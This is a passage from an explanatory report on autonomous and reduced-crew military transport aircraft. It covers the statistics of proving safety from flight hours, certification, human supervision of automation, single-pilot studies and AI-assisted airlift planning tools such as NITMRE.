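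The Ukrainian evacuations described earlier come closest to filling two of these gaps, since they carried real casualties through an area where Russian forces jam signals. But there were only three, all in small multi-rotor drones, so they provide little evidence about transport aircraft.

These omissions matter more than the number of hours. A million uneventful hours over Arizona would show that the software flies very well there, but if jamming made it fail one landing in ten, nobody would learn this from the record.

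### Why the target takes 300,000 hours

Even for peaceful flying, the trials are too short to establish a low accident rate. Suppose the Air Force wanted to know that an uncrewed aircraft has fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 flight hours, which is about the level of its crewed transports. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *r*, the testers need enough hours that an aircraft at that rate would have stayed accident-free less than one time in twenty:

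e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = 3.0, and *T* = 3.0 / 0.00001 = 300,000 hours.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the highest accident rate consistent with a record of no accidents. In the table, the figure for all of Joby's flights assumes that none ended in an accident.

| Record without an accident | Flight hours | Highest rate not ruled out, per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk with nobody aboard, October 2022 | 2.4 | 125,000 |
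| Caravan in the Pacific exercise, 2025 | about 40 | 7,500 |
| Joby's Caravan, all flights to September 2026 | about 800 | 375 |
| Ten Caravans for a year (hypothetical) | 10,000 | 30 |
| The Air Force's assumed target | 300,000 | 1 |

A rate of 7,500 crashes per 100,000 hours is about one crash every 13 hours. Nobody believes the Caravan is that dangerous, and people who know its design have good engineering reasons not to, but 40 hours of flying cannot rule out that rate.

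A single aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year would need 300 years to complete the required 300,000 hours, and a fleet of 100 would need three. An aircraft type twice as safe as required, averaging one accident in 200,000 hours, would still fail the test nearly four times out of five. A fleet of them would have 1.5 accidents on average over the 300,000 hours, and only a 22 percent chance of having none. After one accident, the testers would need about 474,000 hours in total to reach the same confidence.

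The K-MAX is the only aircraft here with a recorded accident. Its one crash in about 1,900 flights is consistent, at the same level of confidence, with a true rate as high as one in 400. If the flights averaged an hour, which is only a guess, the observed rate was about 50 crashes per 100,000 flight hours. That rate was acceptable for delivering food and water by helicopter in a war, when the alternative was a convoy on mined roads. It would be acceptable for carrying the wounded only if the alternative was very bad.

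All this assumes that the aircraft stays the same. Sikorsky's engineers told The War Zone that they use comments from exercises to make continuing software updates. The updates are sensible, but an hour flown with last year's software is weaker evidence that this year's is safe. A small correction to the tablet display matters little, whereas a new method of recognising obstacles could make much of the earlier evidence about landings out of date.

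### How certification makes up the difference

Regulators faced the limits of flight testing long before anyone automated a cargo aircraft. American and European rules for large airliners require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't cover enough hours to confirm a rate that low. Engineers instead list each system's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and calculate the likelihood of each failure from the failure rates of the parts.

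If a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and an aircraft has two that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. With three, the chance that all fail is 1 in a trillion. But a shared cause, such as a software error or a lightning strike, can stop all the computers at once. If one failure in a hundred has such a cause, the chance of losing every computer is 1 in a million per hour, and adding a third computer barely reduces it. Much of certification consists of looking for these shared causes.

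Testing the parts separately also accumulates test hours much faster. A company can run 100 control motors continuously on benches and collect 300,000 motor-hours in 125 days. It can also simulate an engine failure thousands of times, across a wide range of heights and winds. But simulated landings are only as reliable as the simulation. If its designers left out the dust that a helicopter stirs up, even a million successful simulated landings would not show whether the helicopter can land safely in dust.

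Software needs a different approach because it does not wear out. Under the usual aviation standard, developers must trace each piece of critical code to a written requirement and test it thoroughly. This works for a program that lowers the flaps at a set speed, but much less well for software that has learned from examples to recognise a runway, because no one can write down exactly what it should do with every image. Developers can limit the danger by having simpler software check the result and, for instance, reject any landing spot that the lidar measures as too steep.

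Converting an aircraft that regulators have already certified, as Joby does with the Caravan, saves a lot of this work because the engine, wings and landing gear have long track records. But some of the original safety analysis relied on a pilot. If the rules allowed for a faulty airspeed gauge because a pilot would notice it and use the standby instrument, that reasoning no longer holds when the cockpit is empty. The company has to find every such assumption and either add equipment or show that the software can do what the pilot did.

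The American conversions have not completed this process. The Caravan that crossed the country held an experimental certificate for research and development, and the rules required a qualified safety pilot on board, as New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* reports. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American civil regulator, accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plan, which meant they agreed on what the company had to prove. The company was still working towards approval two years later, and its senior vice president gave the certification timetable as one reason its aircraft had missed the Pacific exercise.

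Armed forces can also approve their own aircraft, and Merlin's 2024 flights took place under a temporary military release. NATO has a separate airworthiness standard, STANAG 4671, for fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. An uncrewed Caravan, at about 4,000 kilograms, would fall within those limits, but a C-130 or tanker would be far too heavy. Allies would therefore have to agree on how to assess the larger aircraft's airworthiness before it could fly routinely over Europe.

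### Accident rates of transports and large drones

Large military drones have flown millions of hours, so their record offers some evidence where trial data are missing. The US Air Force counts "Class A" mishaps, which involve a death or permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft, or damage above a threshold of a few million dollars. Over their long service lives, the C-130 and the KC-135 have had fewer than one per 100,000 flight hours. The MQ-9 Reaper, a single-engine armed drone that pilots fly from the ground, has had about four, and the older Predator about seven.

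The gap between the Reaper and the C-130 is even larger per flight than per hour. Suppose a Reaper flight lasts 16 hours and a C-130 flight three, and the C-130 has 0.8 serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. The Reaper then has one serious mishap in about 1,600 flights and the C-130 one in about 42,000. That is about a 27-fold difference per flight, compared with fivefold per hour. The per-flight comparison is more relevant to someone about to put a patient aboard, though it is unfair to the Reaper because its flights last so much longer.

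The Reaper's higher mishap rate reflects more than the absence of a crew, so it does not show that removing the crew makes an aircraft five times as dangerous. The Reaper has one engine where the C-130 has four, and the Air Force accepted less backup equipment on an aircraft with nobody inside. Early drones also crashed while their remote pilots were landing them by hand, a problem that automatic landing largely removes. The cost threshold for Class A mishaps also affects the two types differently. An expensive engine failure on a C-17 can count as Class A even if the aircraft lands safely, whereas a Class A Reaper mishap has more often ended in a wreck.

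The records also leave out aircraft that the enemy shot down, since the Air Force counts those separately as combat losses. Neither figure is therefore a basis for predicting what would happen to a cargo drone flying to a garrison under missile attack.

Software may do better than crews in some ways. By 2024 the Air Force had lost one C-17 in a crash, in Alaska in 2010, when a pilot practising for an air show turned so steeply that the aircraft stalled. Software with proper limits would not have flown that manoeuvre. But there is no record of the accidents that crews prevented by noticing a problem, so counting only pilots' errors overstates the benefit of removing pilots.

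The acceptable loss rate depends on the load. Fifty cargo drones flying 1,000 hours a year each would lose about two aircraft a year at the Reaper's rate, and one every two years at the rate of one per 100,000 hours. A commander might well accept losing two small aircraft and their rations, provided no one on the ground was hurt. If the same drones carried patients, either rate would mean deaths. The trials so far justify uncrewed cargo flights over thinly populated areas, where the Air Force could learn more at little risk, but not carrying passengers when a crewed aircraft is available. Most of the public test flights of a converted Caravan had a pilot aboard for this reason.

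The Air Force's next announced trial is longer but still small. Under a $17.4 million deal, Reliable Robotics is to convert a Caravan for the service to operate for about a year, probably in the Pacific. Flying 1,000 hours without an accident would rule out only accident rates above 300 per 100,000 hours. The Air Force could learn far more by recording each time a person had to step in and replaying it in a simulator to see what would have happened otherwise. If people had to step in once every 200 hours, and one in 50 of those takeovers prevented a crash, the aircraft would have crashed about ten times per 100,000 hours on its own. This estimate would be rough and would depend on people stepping in when they should, but it would take one year of flying instead of three hundred.

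## Whether human supervision makes automated flight safer

Most plans for automated flight keep a person aboard or on the ground to catch the software's mistakes. Decades of research on automated cockpits suggest that this person will often act late or not at all. Supervision can still make a flight safer, particularly when the software makes frequent mistakes and the person has minutes rather than seconds to correct them.

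### Why people who monitor automation react late

A pilot who flies by hand learns a lot about the aircraft without trying. If ice builds up on a C-130's wings, she has to keep adding power to hold her speed, and she soon wonders why. An automatic throttle adds the power for her, so she may learn of the ice only when the engines are at full power and the autopilot disconnects, leaving her to fly an aircraft that is close to stalling.

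The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes people who supervise automated systems as "out of the loop", meaning that they are slow to notice that something has gone wrong and then slow to work out what it is. The report came from the office of the service's chief scientist, which advised the Air Force but did not set its policy. Mica Endsley, who held the post at the time, was known for her research on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

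The report traces the loss of awareness to three causes. Displays often show little of what the automation is doing. Monitoring is tedious, and people's vigilance can drop after as little as 30 minutes. People also process information more passively when they watch a task than when they do it.

Air France flight 447 is an example of a failed takeover. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and neither of them ever recognised the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

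Rare failures are the hardest for a supervisor to catch, so improving the software can make the same person a worse supervisor. If the software needs help on one flight in ten, she expects trouble and looks for it. If it needs help on one flight in a thousand, she learns that looking almost never turns up a problem, and she gets almost no practice at taking over.

Later experiments support this account, though the evidence is less clear than it appears from their headline numbers. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people in a simulated patrol aircraft that flew itself. They had to classify ships along a coast while the aircraft stayed out of range of the armed ones. One version of the software flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer the aircraft around the armed ships. The other avoided them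 by itself.

The second version took much less damage when there were many ships, although missions took longer. But it sometimes failed to find a safe path through the ships, and then flew into an enemy's range without warning the participant. Participants were there as the backup, but some did not reroute it by hand and so took the damage.

The researchers also tested awareness with a question after each run. In the busy runs, 70.3 percent of participants passed with the fixed pattern and 44.4 percent with the software that avoided ships. These figures are not fully comparable because the questions differed. Participants estimated how many red targets had appeared after the fixed-pattern runs, but named the emptiest quarter of the search area after the others, which may simply be harder to remember. Eye-tracking data showed that they looked at the control screen about as much in both kinds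 of run. If awareness did fall with the ship-avoiding software, a camera that checks whether a supervisor is watching the screen would not have detected it.

### When a supervisor lowers the accident rate

A supervisor can also cause accidents, for example by overruling software that was right. Let *e* be the chance that the software makes an error that would destroy the aircraft on a given flight. Let *d* be the chance that the supervisor notices such an error and corrects it in time, and *f* the chance that she wrecks a flight that the software would have completed safely. The chance of an accident is then:

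- without a supervisor: *e*
- with a supervisor: *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

When *e* is small, supervision helps if *e* × *d* is greater than *f*. The table uses invented figures for accidents and errors per 100,000 flights. It assumes that the supervisor catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

| Software | Fatal software errors | Share the supervisor catches | Accidents the supervisor causes | Total without her | Total with her |
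|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 80% | 1 | 100 | 21 |
| Improved | 10 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Mature | 1 | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the supervisor catches nearly a third of the errors but still makes flying more dangerous. Nobody has published values of *d* or *f* for an uncrewed transport, so we don't know how good the software would have to be before supervision had this effect. Today's trial aircraft are probably much closer to the top row, which is a good reason to keep safety pilots aboard for now. Later, operators could reduce *f* by limiting what the supervisor can command. For instance, she might be able to choose another airfield but not to steer the aircraft by hand just above the runway.

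### A medic aboard an autonomous helicopter

On an evacuation flight without pilots, a medic might be the only person on board able to supervise the aircraft. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has built a simulator to find out how well a medic could do this.

*Human AI Collaboration* (Agbeyibor, 2024) gives preliminary results for nine emergency medical technicians and a doctor, none of whom had experience of flying or programming AI. They sat in a mock helicopter cabin with a touchscreen for communicating with the AI pilot. Their patient was a premature baby in an incubator who needed heart surgery. One run was uneventful, and the others added an obstacle on the landing zone, worsening weather or an emergency with the patient. Throughout, the medics had to record the baby's heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure when prompted, so that the researchers could measure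 delays and mistakes in their medical work.

The participants completed their missions, but they made more errors as the scenarios became more complicated. They asked for a clearer view of how the AI reached its decisions, and for a voice interface because they needed their hands for the patient. They also wanted the AI to account for which phases of treatment were critical. This matters in flight because an otherwise harmless sharp turn could come while a medic is inserting a needle.

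*Human-AI Interaction in Autonomous Medical Evacuation Helicopters* (Doda, Feigh and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator and a larger trial. The 22 participants were qualified as emergency medical technicians, nurses or doctors. They faced four kinds of emergency: a medical one, an empty fuel tank, a miscalibrated pressure sensor and an engine failure. The researchers measured the participants' performance and asked for their own assessments.

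The researchers concluded that medical staff with no aviation training could carry out evacuations effectively with an AI pilot, even in unforeseen situations. Response times indicated that the medics perceived and handled the various emergencies differently. The abstract does not give the response times or error rates, so "effectively" could mean anything from a prompt, correct response to a slow one that happened to do no harm in a simulator.

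Even a perfect score would not show that the medic made the flight safer. Researchers would also need to run the same emergencies with the AI pilot alone, and again with a trained pilot in the cabin. If the AI did just as well alone, the medic's ability to cope would be useful to know about, but it would not justify counting her as a safety measure.

Whether human supervision makes automated flight safer probably depends on the emergency. When fuel runs low, the AI can calculate which landing sites are within range, and the medic knows which of them has a surgeon and how long the patient can wait. She perhaps has several minutes to contribute what she knows. When an engine fails at low height, the software has to start responding before anyone could explain the problem to her. The hardest case would be a fuel problem just as the patient stops breathing, because a medic aboard might then ignore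 the aircraft altogether, and most people would want her to.

### What crews prevent and what they cause

Pilots make errors, but they also manage malfunctions. Holbrook and Null, two NASA researchers, cite studies that implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, which seems a strong reason to remove people. They contrast this with a 2013 joint government and industry report on normal airline flights, which found that pilots intervened to manage a malfunction on 20 percent of the flights observed.

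These percentages refer to very different totals. Suppose airlines have 1.5 accidents per million flights. Over a million flights, human error would then contribute to at most 1.2 accidents, and crews would manage malfunctions on 200,000 flights. If only one malfunction in about 167,000 would have led to an accident without the crew, crews would have prevented as many accidents as their errors contributed to.

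Many of those malfunctions were presumably minor, however, and software could have handled some of the rest, so the calculation does not show how many accidents a crew prevents. Hardly any data exist on that number, according to *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which describes a joint NASA and FAA test in a Boeing 737 simulator. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report, warns that designers who plan to remove people based on accident data are relying on a small and unrepresentative sample.

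Individual accidents offer evidence both for and against the view that human supervision makes automated flight safer. A study sponsored by the FAA reviewed five accidents and 20 pilots' reports of malfunctions. Everyone survived in three of the five accidents. The crew of US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. A Qantas crew landed an Airbus A380 in 2010 after an exploding engine damaged many of its systems. Another Qantas crew regained control of an A330 in 2008 after its computers, acting on false data, pitched the nose down and injured many of the people aboard.

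The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly. The same fault had appeared on the first aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit reportedly helped the crew switch off the motor that the software was controlling, which seems to have saved the flight. The two pilots on the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air flight 610, did not know that the software existed and could not prevent the crash.

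Fatigue is the clearest example of how people cause accidents. In August 1993 a DC-8 cargo aircraft flying from Norfolk, Virginia, to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay crashed just short of the runway after its captain turned too steeply on the approach. He had been awake for more than 23 hours. American investigators named the crew's fatigue as the probable cause. The other two people in the cockpit had worked the same long day, so they were poor protection against the captain's tiredness.

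In *Human Factors, Fatigue, and the Future of Safety in AMC Operations*, Fosnot lists the effects of fatigue on mobility crews: slower reactions, lapses of attention, shortcuts and missed cues, often without the tired person realising it. She gives no accident figures. A supervisor on the ground can get just as tired and has fewer tasks to help them stay awake.

### Flying with one pilot

In October 2022, as part of Air Mobility Command's skeleton-crew experiments, a KC-46 tanker from McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas flew with a boom operator and one pilot instead of the usual two. They flew a complete mission, including take-off, refuelling and landing, with an instructor pilot aboard as a safety observer.

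The KC-46's boom operator works at a station behind the cockpit, so the pilot had no co-pilot to share the work while another aircraft was flying a few metres away. The demonstration showed that a well-prepared pilot could manage this on a planned flight. It did not test what a boom operator could do if the pilot collapsed, and the observer was there partly so that the boom operator would not have to handle that emergency alone.

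EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied the question in more depth for airliners. It examined a scheme in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise, as well as flights with a single pilot throughout. The scheme had to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the risk assessment that Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out for the agency.

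Researchers found that equivalent safety between single-pilot and two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists the equipment EASA wants first: systems to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups.

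IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, cites the finding in its campaign against single-pilot flight. It lists incapacitation, fatigue, excessive workload, security and threats that a lone pilot might not manage before they lead to errors. Its members have jobs at stake, but these concerns are sensible, and the federation says the agency's own assessment also identified them. A pilot who has been asleep may also need several minutes to become fully alert. On the Air France flight, the two pilots at the controls were awake and still needed help sooner than the captain could give it.

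The European result is that researchers could not show one pilot in cruise to be as safe as the present arrangement. It does not prove that having one pilot is dangerous. Equal safety is a demanding standard, and a commander in wartime might accept a lower one, especially if the alternative was to leave a tanker on the ground within range of enemy missiles. That argument is much weaker for a peacetime flight with patients aboard.

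Technology could deal with part of the risk. The U.S. Army's *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots* describes a 2025 test in which the pilot of a Black Hawk with autonomous flight capabilities wore an armband that monitored his physiology. Such a system could detect that a pilot has lost consciousness and let the software land. Confusion is harder to detect, because a pilot who doesn't realize he is flying towards the wrong valley may still have a normal pulse.

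### Experiments on people and AI working together

Research outside aviation gives a broader idea of what happens when people and AI share a task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

On average, the combination did worse than the better partner working alone, with an effect size (Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations) of −0.23. If scores follow a normal curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. The combination did better than people working without AI, by 0.64, which corresponds to about the 74th percentile of their scores. AI therefore improved people's work, but in many of the experiments AI alone would have done even better.

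Combining people and AI lowered performance on decisions, such as classifying an image or making a forecast, with an effect of −0.27. The effect was +0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the true effect could be zero. Combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. The loss may occur because people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

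For the C-130, this suggests letting software alone handle tasks it plainly does better than the pilot, such as holding a steady speed, and having it help her with tasks she does better, such as judging whether an unfamiliar airstrip is safe. It is hard to know beforehand which tasks software will do better. It may be better at choosing a runway on 99 days out of 100 and much worse on the day a truck is parked on the runway.

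The meta-analysis is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because it measures average performance. A supervisor who makes 100 decisions slightly worse and prevents one crash would look bad in most of these experiments. In most of them, a person also received advice and then decided, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while its supervisor decides.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military pilots a computer exercise that combined several flying-related tasks. The pilots could switch on automation for four of the tasks, and it was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. Their scores rose by about one point for each additional 10 percent of the time they used it, but they did not feel less busy.

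How much the pilots said they trusted automation did not predict how much they used it, so an air force cannot find out whether its crews rely too heavily on software just by asking them. The pilots were more likely to accept the automation's prompts when their workload was high. This is worrying for supervision because a busy person has the least time to check whether a prompt is right.

Laboratory results apply only partly to aircrew. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, note that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. The participants in the patrol experiment were 23 years old on average, were not pilots and received $50 each. Trained crews know more about aircraft and practise emergencies, so they should do better.

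In other respects, laboratory studies probably make supervision look easier than it is. A participant in a study of emergencies expects something to go wrong within the hour. A supervisor who watches 100 flights a year, with one dangerous failure in every 200, would wait two years on average to see one, and it might come in the sixth hour of a night shift. A short simulator session can't reproduce the boredom of that wait, so these studies are better evidence of whether people understand a failure once they know of it than of whether they would notice it.

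### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor first needs enough time to act. Two aircraft approaching each other may leave her 30 seconds. If she takes 10 seconds to notice the warning, 15 to understand it and 10 to act, she is too late even before any delay on the satellite link. Software has to handle such problems without her. The F-16 fighter already has a collision-avoidance system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control at the last moment, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In this case the software supervises the pilot, and it has saved several pilots. A human supervisor is much better suited to problems that leave more time, such as an error in the fuel plan that appears an hour from the island.

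The time a supervisor has for each aircraft also depends on how many she is watching. Suppose she supervises five cargo drones, and each needs her attention for six minutes in an hour. When one needs her, the chance that at least one of the other four does too is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. This assumes that the drones' problems are unrelated, but a thunderstorm or a jammer could affect all five at once. An air force that sets her workload by an ordinary day will then have too few supervisors.

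The operator also needs to know what the software is doing and why, and above all when it has reached its limits. In the patrol experiment, a simple alarm when the software found no safe path would have helped more than reminders to stay alert. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* summarises later work in the same simulator, in which teams performed better when the software showed more of its plans and reasoning. Agbeyibor also developed software that adjusts its safety margins to how attentive the operator is. This is a sensible way to allow for changes in attention, though it relies on measuring attention correctly.

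Information helps supervisors most when they have to use it. Professor Amy Pritchett argues that letting software take the controls while people passively watch is a mistake, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. Agbeyibor's preliminary results from the patrol experiments showed that awareness was highest when participants had to evaluate the software's suggestions. The U.S. Air Force report likewise favours intermediate levels of automation because they keep people active.

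The order of the person's decision and the software's recommendation can also matter. People tend to favour a recommendation they see before deciding, even when it is wrong. The same report found that software works much better when it critiques a decision the person has already made. When fog closes the island's runway, the pilot could pick another airfield before seeing the software's choice, and the software could then flag that the airfield she picked has no fuel. This takes longer, so it suits a diversion with an hour's fuel left better than an engine fire.

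Training has to include unannounced failures. A simulator session called "engine failure" teaches a supervisor what to do after she has recognised the failure, but she is most likely to make a mistake in recognising it. Airport security services insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners looking for something they almost never see. An air force could do the same with simulated faults on a supervisor's display, provided the faults could never affect the real aircraft. It would then also be able to measure how many faults each supervisor catches, which is the missing *d* in the calculation above.

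Finally, a supervisor needs real authority to overrule the machine. Engineers can build part of this into the software. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, designed a machine copilot for an air taxi and proved mathematically that their model of the team obeyed certain rules. Under one rule, the aircraft keeps using a position sensor if the copilot judges it unreliable but the pilot disagrees. This rule applies even when the pilot is wrong, so if tall buildings have distorted the GPS signal and the pilot trusts it anyway, the aircraft will follow the bad signal.

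The researchers deferred the question of what should happen when the pilot answers late or not at all. This may be the most important case for an uncrewed transport, because its supervisor may be busy, asleep or out of contact. Designers have to choose a default action for each decision. A drone circling with plenty of fuel can safely wait for an answer, but one descending towards a blocked runway should climb away unless someone tells it otherwise.

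A supervisor's authority to stop a flight also depends on the organisation. Neither the co-pilot nor the safety observer aboard the C-17 that crashed in Alaska stopped the pilot's steep turn. A supervisor who is junior to the officer waiting for the cargo, or who must justify delays but not approvals, will find it just as hard to stop a flight. A commander can make this easier by letting the supervisor hold an aircraft without first proving that the software is wrong, and by reviewing approved flights as carefully as stopped ones.

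## Planning, dispatch and replanning in flight

A supervisor can hold or divert one aircraft, but planners decide much earlier which aircraft flies, what it carries and when it should arrive. Software can help them with four jobs: finding information, proposing plans, choosing one and issuing the order. When fog closes the C-130's island airfield, somebody has to find out which runways are open, work out a few ways to deliver the rations, pick one, and tell the crew and the people waiting on the ground.

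According to Garamone's *Center serves as hub for air mobility operations*, the 618th Air Operations Center both plans American flights between theatres and issues the orders for them. For combat missions within a theatre, a daily air tasking order formally assigns aircraft their tasks. U.S. Air Forces Central, which runs American air operations in the Middle East, plans tanker support at least 24 hours ahead and settles it last, just before publishing the order.

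Software that is good enough for searching may not be good enough for issuing orders, because a wrong search result may waste five minutes of a planner's time, while the same mistake in an order can send an aircraft to a closed runway.

### NITMRE and the search for information

NITMRE, the system the 618th Air Operations Center is developing, mostly finds information. The centre's controllers direct about a thousand aircraft and exchange hundreds of chat messages a day with crews, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning*. One of several tools the laboratory is building for NITMRE groups messages on the same subject under a short heading, such as a warning that crew members lack visas for Congo and may be late. It also summarises the discussion and links to the original messages.

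Another tool searches chat messages by meaning, so a controller who asks why an aircraft is delayed should find a message about a broken fuel truck. The chat service's own search engine may miss that message because it returns only messages that contain every word of the query.

The links let a planner check a summary by opening the three messages behind it instead of reading the whole day's chat. They don't help the planner notice a message that the software wrongly left out.

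In *Leveraging AI to enhance Air Operations Centers*, Davis and Brun quote Colonel Joseph Monaco, the centre's director of strategy, as saying that NITMRE "builds the information layer" and pushes information to the people who need it. Flagging the missions that need attention is still a kind of search, but it affects planning because staff are likely to fix problems in the order they see them.

The laboratory is also developing a tool that predicts how long a particular cargo will take to unload. An airfield that can unload two aircraft at a time can handle 48 a day if each takes an hour, but only 32 if each takes 90 minutes. If unloading took 90 minutes, a plan that assumed an hour would leave aircraft waiting with nowhere to park.

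NITMRE had a practical test in July 2025, when six C-130s carried small loads between Guam and nearby islands during a large American exercise in the Pacific. NITMRE took crew lists from the planners' scheduling system and added new crew members to the right group chats (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). An airman could find a flight's chat by typing in its radio call sign. Crews bound for Tinian could look up how earlier crews had landed there, whom to call about moving cargo, and how far out to call.

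Lieutenant Colonel James Vanderneck, who ran the C-130 detachment, said that most communication problems come from not knowing whom to talk to. If the weather were bad at Wake Island, he said, controllers could use NITMRE to find every flight heading there and post a message telling the crews to turn back. The software would find the flights, but a controller would still decide whether to turn them back.

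All this requires a connection in flight. Transport and tanker crews have long relied on radios that work only within visual range. In the exercise, the C-130 crews used a backpack-sized kit that provides secure and commercial Wi-Fi, so the officer in charge of their flight planning could keep working on the long trip to Guam. Vanderneck said the crews could operate without a connection, but he would have to send them out with more unknowns and therefore more risk. An enemy would have good reason to attack the network. The evidence that the system helped is mainly his account, and the magazine reports no figures for time saved or delays avoided.

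During the exercise, NITMRE also mistakenly added a local command post to a C-130 crew's chat. People at the command post acted on what they saw there and alerted the crew for a flight by mistake. This happened even though the software had only changed the membership of a chat, which looks like one of the safest things to automate. A crew woken by mistake may lose the rest it needs for its real flight.

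Better software would make such errors rarer. A simpler precaution would be a rule that command posts alert crews only on an order from the scheduling system or a named controller, regardless of what appears in a chat. Software could then share information freely without anyone mistaking it for an order.

### Ten tankers in 24 hours

On the night of 13 July 2025, about 400 American, German and French paratroopers jumped over north-eastern Australia after flying about 6,600 miles from Alaska in six C-17s. Ten tankers met the transports about four hours north of Guam and gave them 470,000 pounds of fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Launches a 10-Ship Tanker Sortie in 24 Hours* (2025) reports that planners and maintainers on Guam needed about 24 hours of nearly non-stop work to arrange the refuelling, while also launching smaller missions. The general idea of the jump had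 been in preparation for months, but details such as radio frequencies, take-off times and flight plans were worked out in the last day.

Planning software could not have saved all of those 24 hours, because some of the work was physical. Maintainers worked through the night to get a KC-135 more than 60 years old ready to fly. Lieutenant Colonel Kelsey Payton, who oversaw refuelling in the exercise, was up past one in the morning trying to spare airmen a three-hour wait for fuel trucks. She had spent much of her first few days on the base going from office to office to learn names and telephone numbers. NITMRE might have found those numbers for her.

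Payton also had to bargain over fuel because only about half the tankers meant for the exercise arrived. The others went to support real operations as the United States prepared to strike Iranian nuclear sites. If the C-17 crews ask for 12 tankers and she has ten, she asks whether they can manage with less fuel, and they might agree to take 10,000 pounds less per aircraft. For six C-17s that would save 60,000 pounds, more than the 47,000 pounds that each tanker delivered on average that night.

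Software that treated the original request as fixed would have reported that no plan was possible. Payton knew that the crews had probably asked for more fuel than they needed, and knew whom to ask about reducing the request. A planning program could suggest the same reduction if somebody had entered how much spare fuel each crew wanted and who could agree to less. Without that information, a person has to notice that the request can be changed.

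The crews changed the plan again in the air. One C-17 and one KC-135 carried Wi-Fi kits, which let crews in the two formations talk over a long distance and adjust their rendezvous. Payton recommended having at least one connected aircraft in every formation. This is cheaper than equipping every aircraft, but a formation with only one connected aircraft loses its connection if that aircraft turns back.

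### Airlift replanning as optimisation

Software treats replanning an airlift as an optimisation problem. It must choose which aircraft carries which load, by what route and in what order, within limits such as the weight each aircraft can lift and the number of aircraft each airfield can handle at once. Among the plans that meet these limits, it looks for the one that scores best on criteria that people must define in advance.

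Planning is difficult because there are so many possible plans. Ten aircraft and 20 loads give 10²⁰ ways of assigning loads to aircraft, without counting different routes or timings. An exact method called mixed-integer linear programming can rule out large groups of plans without examining each one, and can prove that the plan it finds is the best. But it has to recalculate the whole solution after a disruption.

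The Air Force Research Laboratory set up the Airlift Challenge, a competition to find faster methods. *Airlift Challenge* (Delanovic, Chiu and Beckus, 2024) describes a simulator in which aircraft move loads between airfields. Each load has a weight and two deadlines. A load that arrives after the first deadline counts as late, and one that has not arrived by the second counts as missed and incurs a heavy penalty. New loads appear and routes close at random. The score depends on missed loads, late loads and the total cost of flying.

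Their paper includes a small planning problem that shows why disruption is hard to handle. Two aircraft start at the first of three airfields. Flying between any two airfields takes two units of time, and loading and unloading take one unit each.

| Load | From | To | Ready at | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airfield 1 | Airfield 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | Airfield 2 | Airfield 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | Airfield 3 | Airfield 1 | 2 | 7 |

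With both aircraft, everything arrives on time. One flies to airfield 3 and delivers load 3 at time 6, and the other delivers load 2 at the same time. Either can then collect load 1 and deliver it at time 14. If one aircraft breaks down before take-off, the other can still deliver load 1 and either load 2 or load 3, but not both. The software can compute this in a fraction of a second. Load 2 or load 3 may be a clinic's blood supply, but the software can't determine which matters more unless somebody has given each a value.

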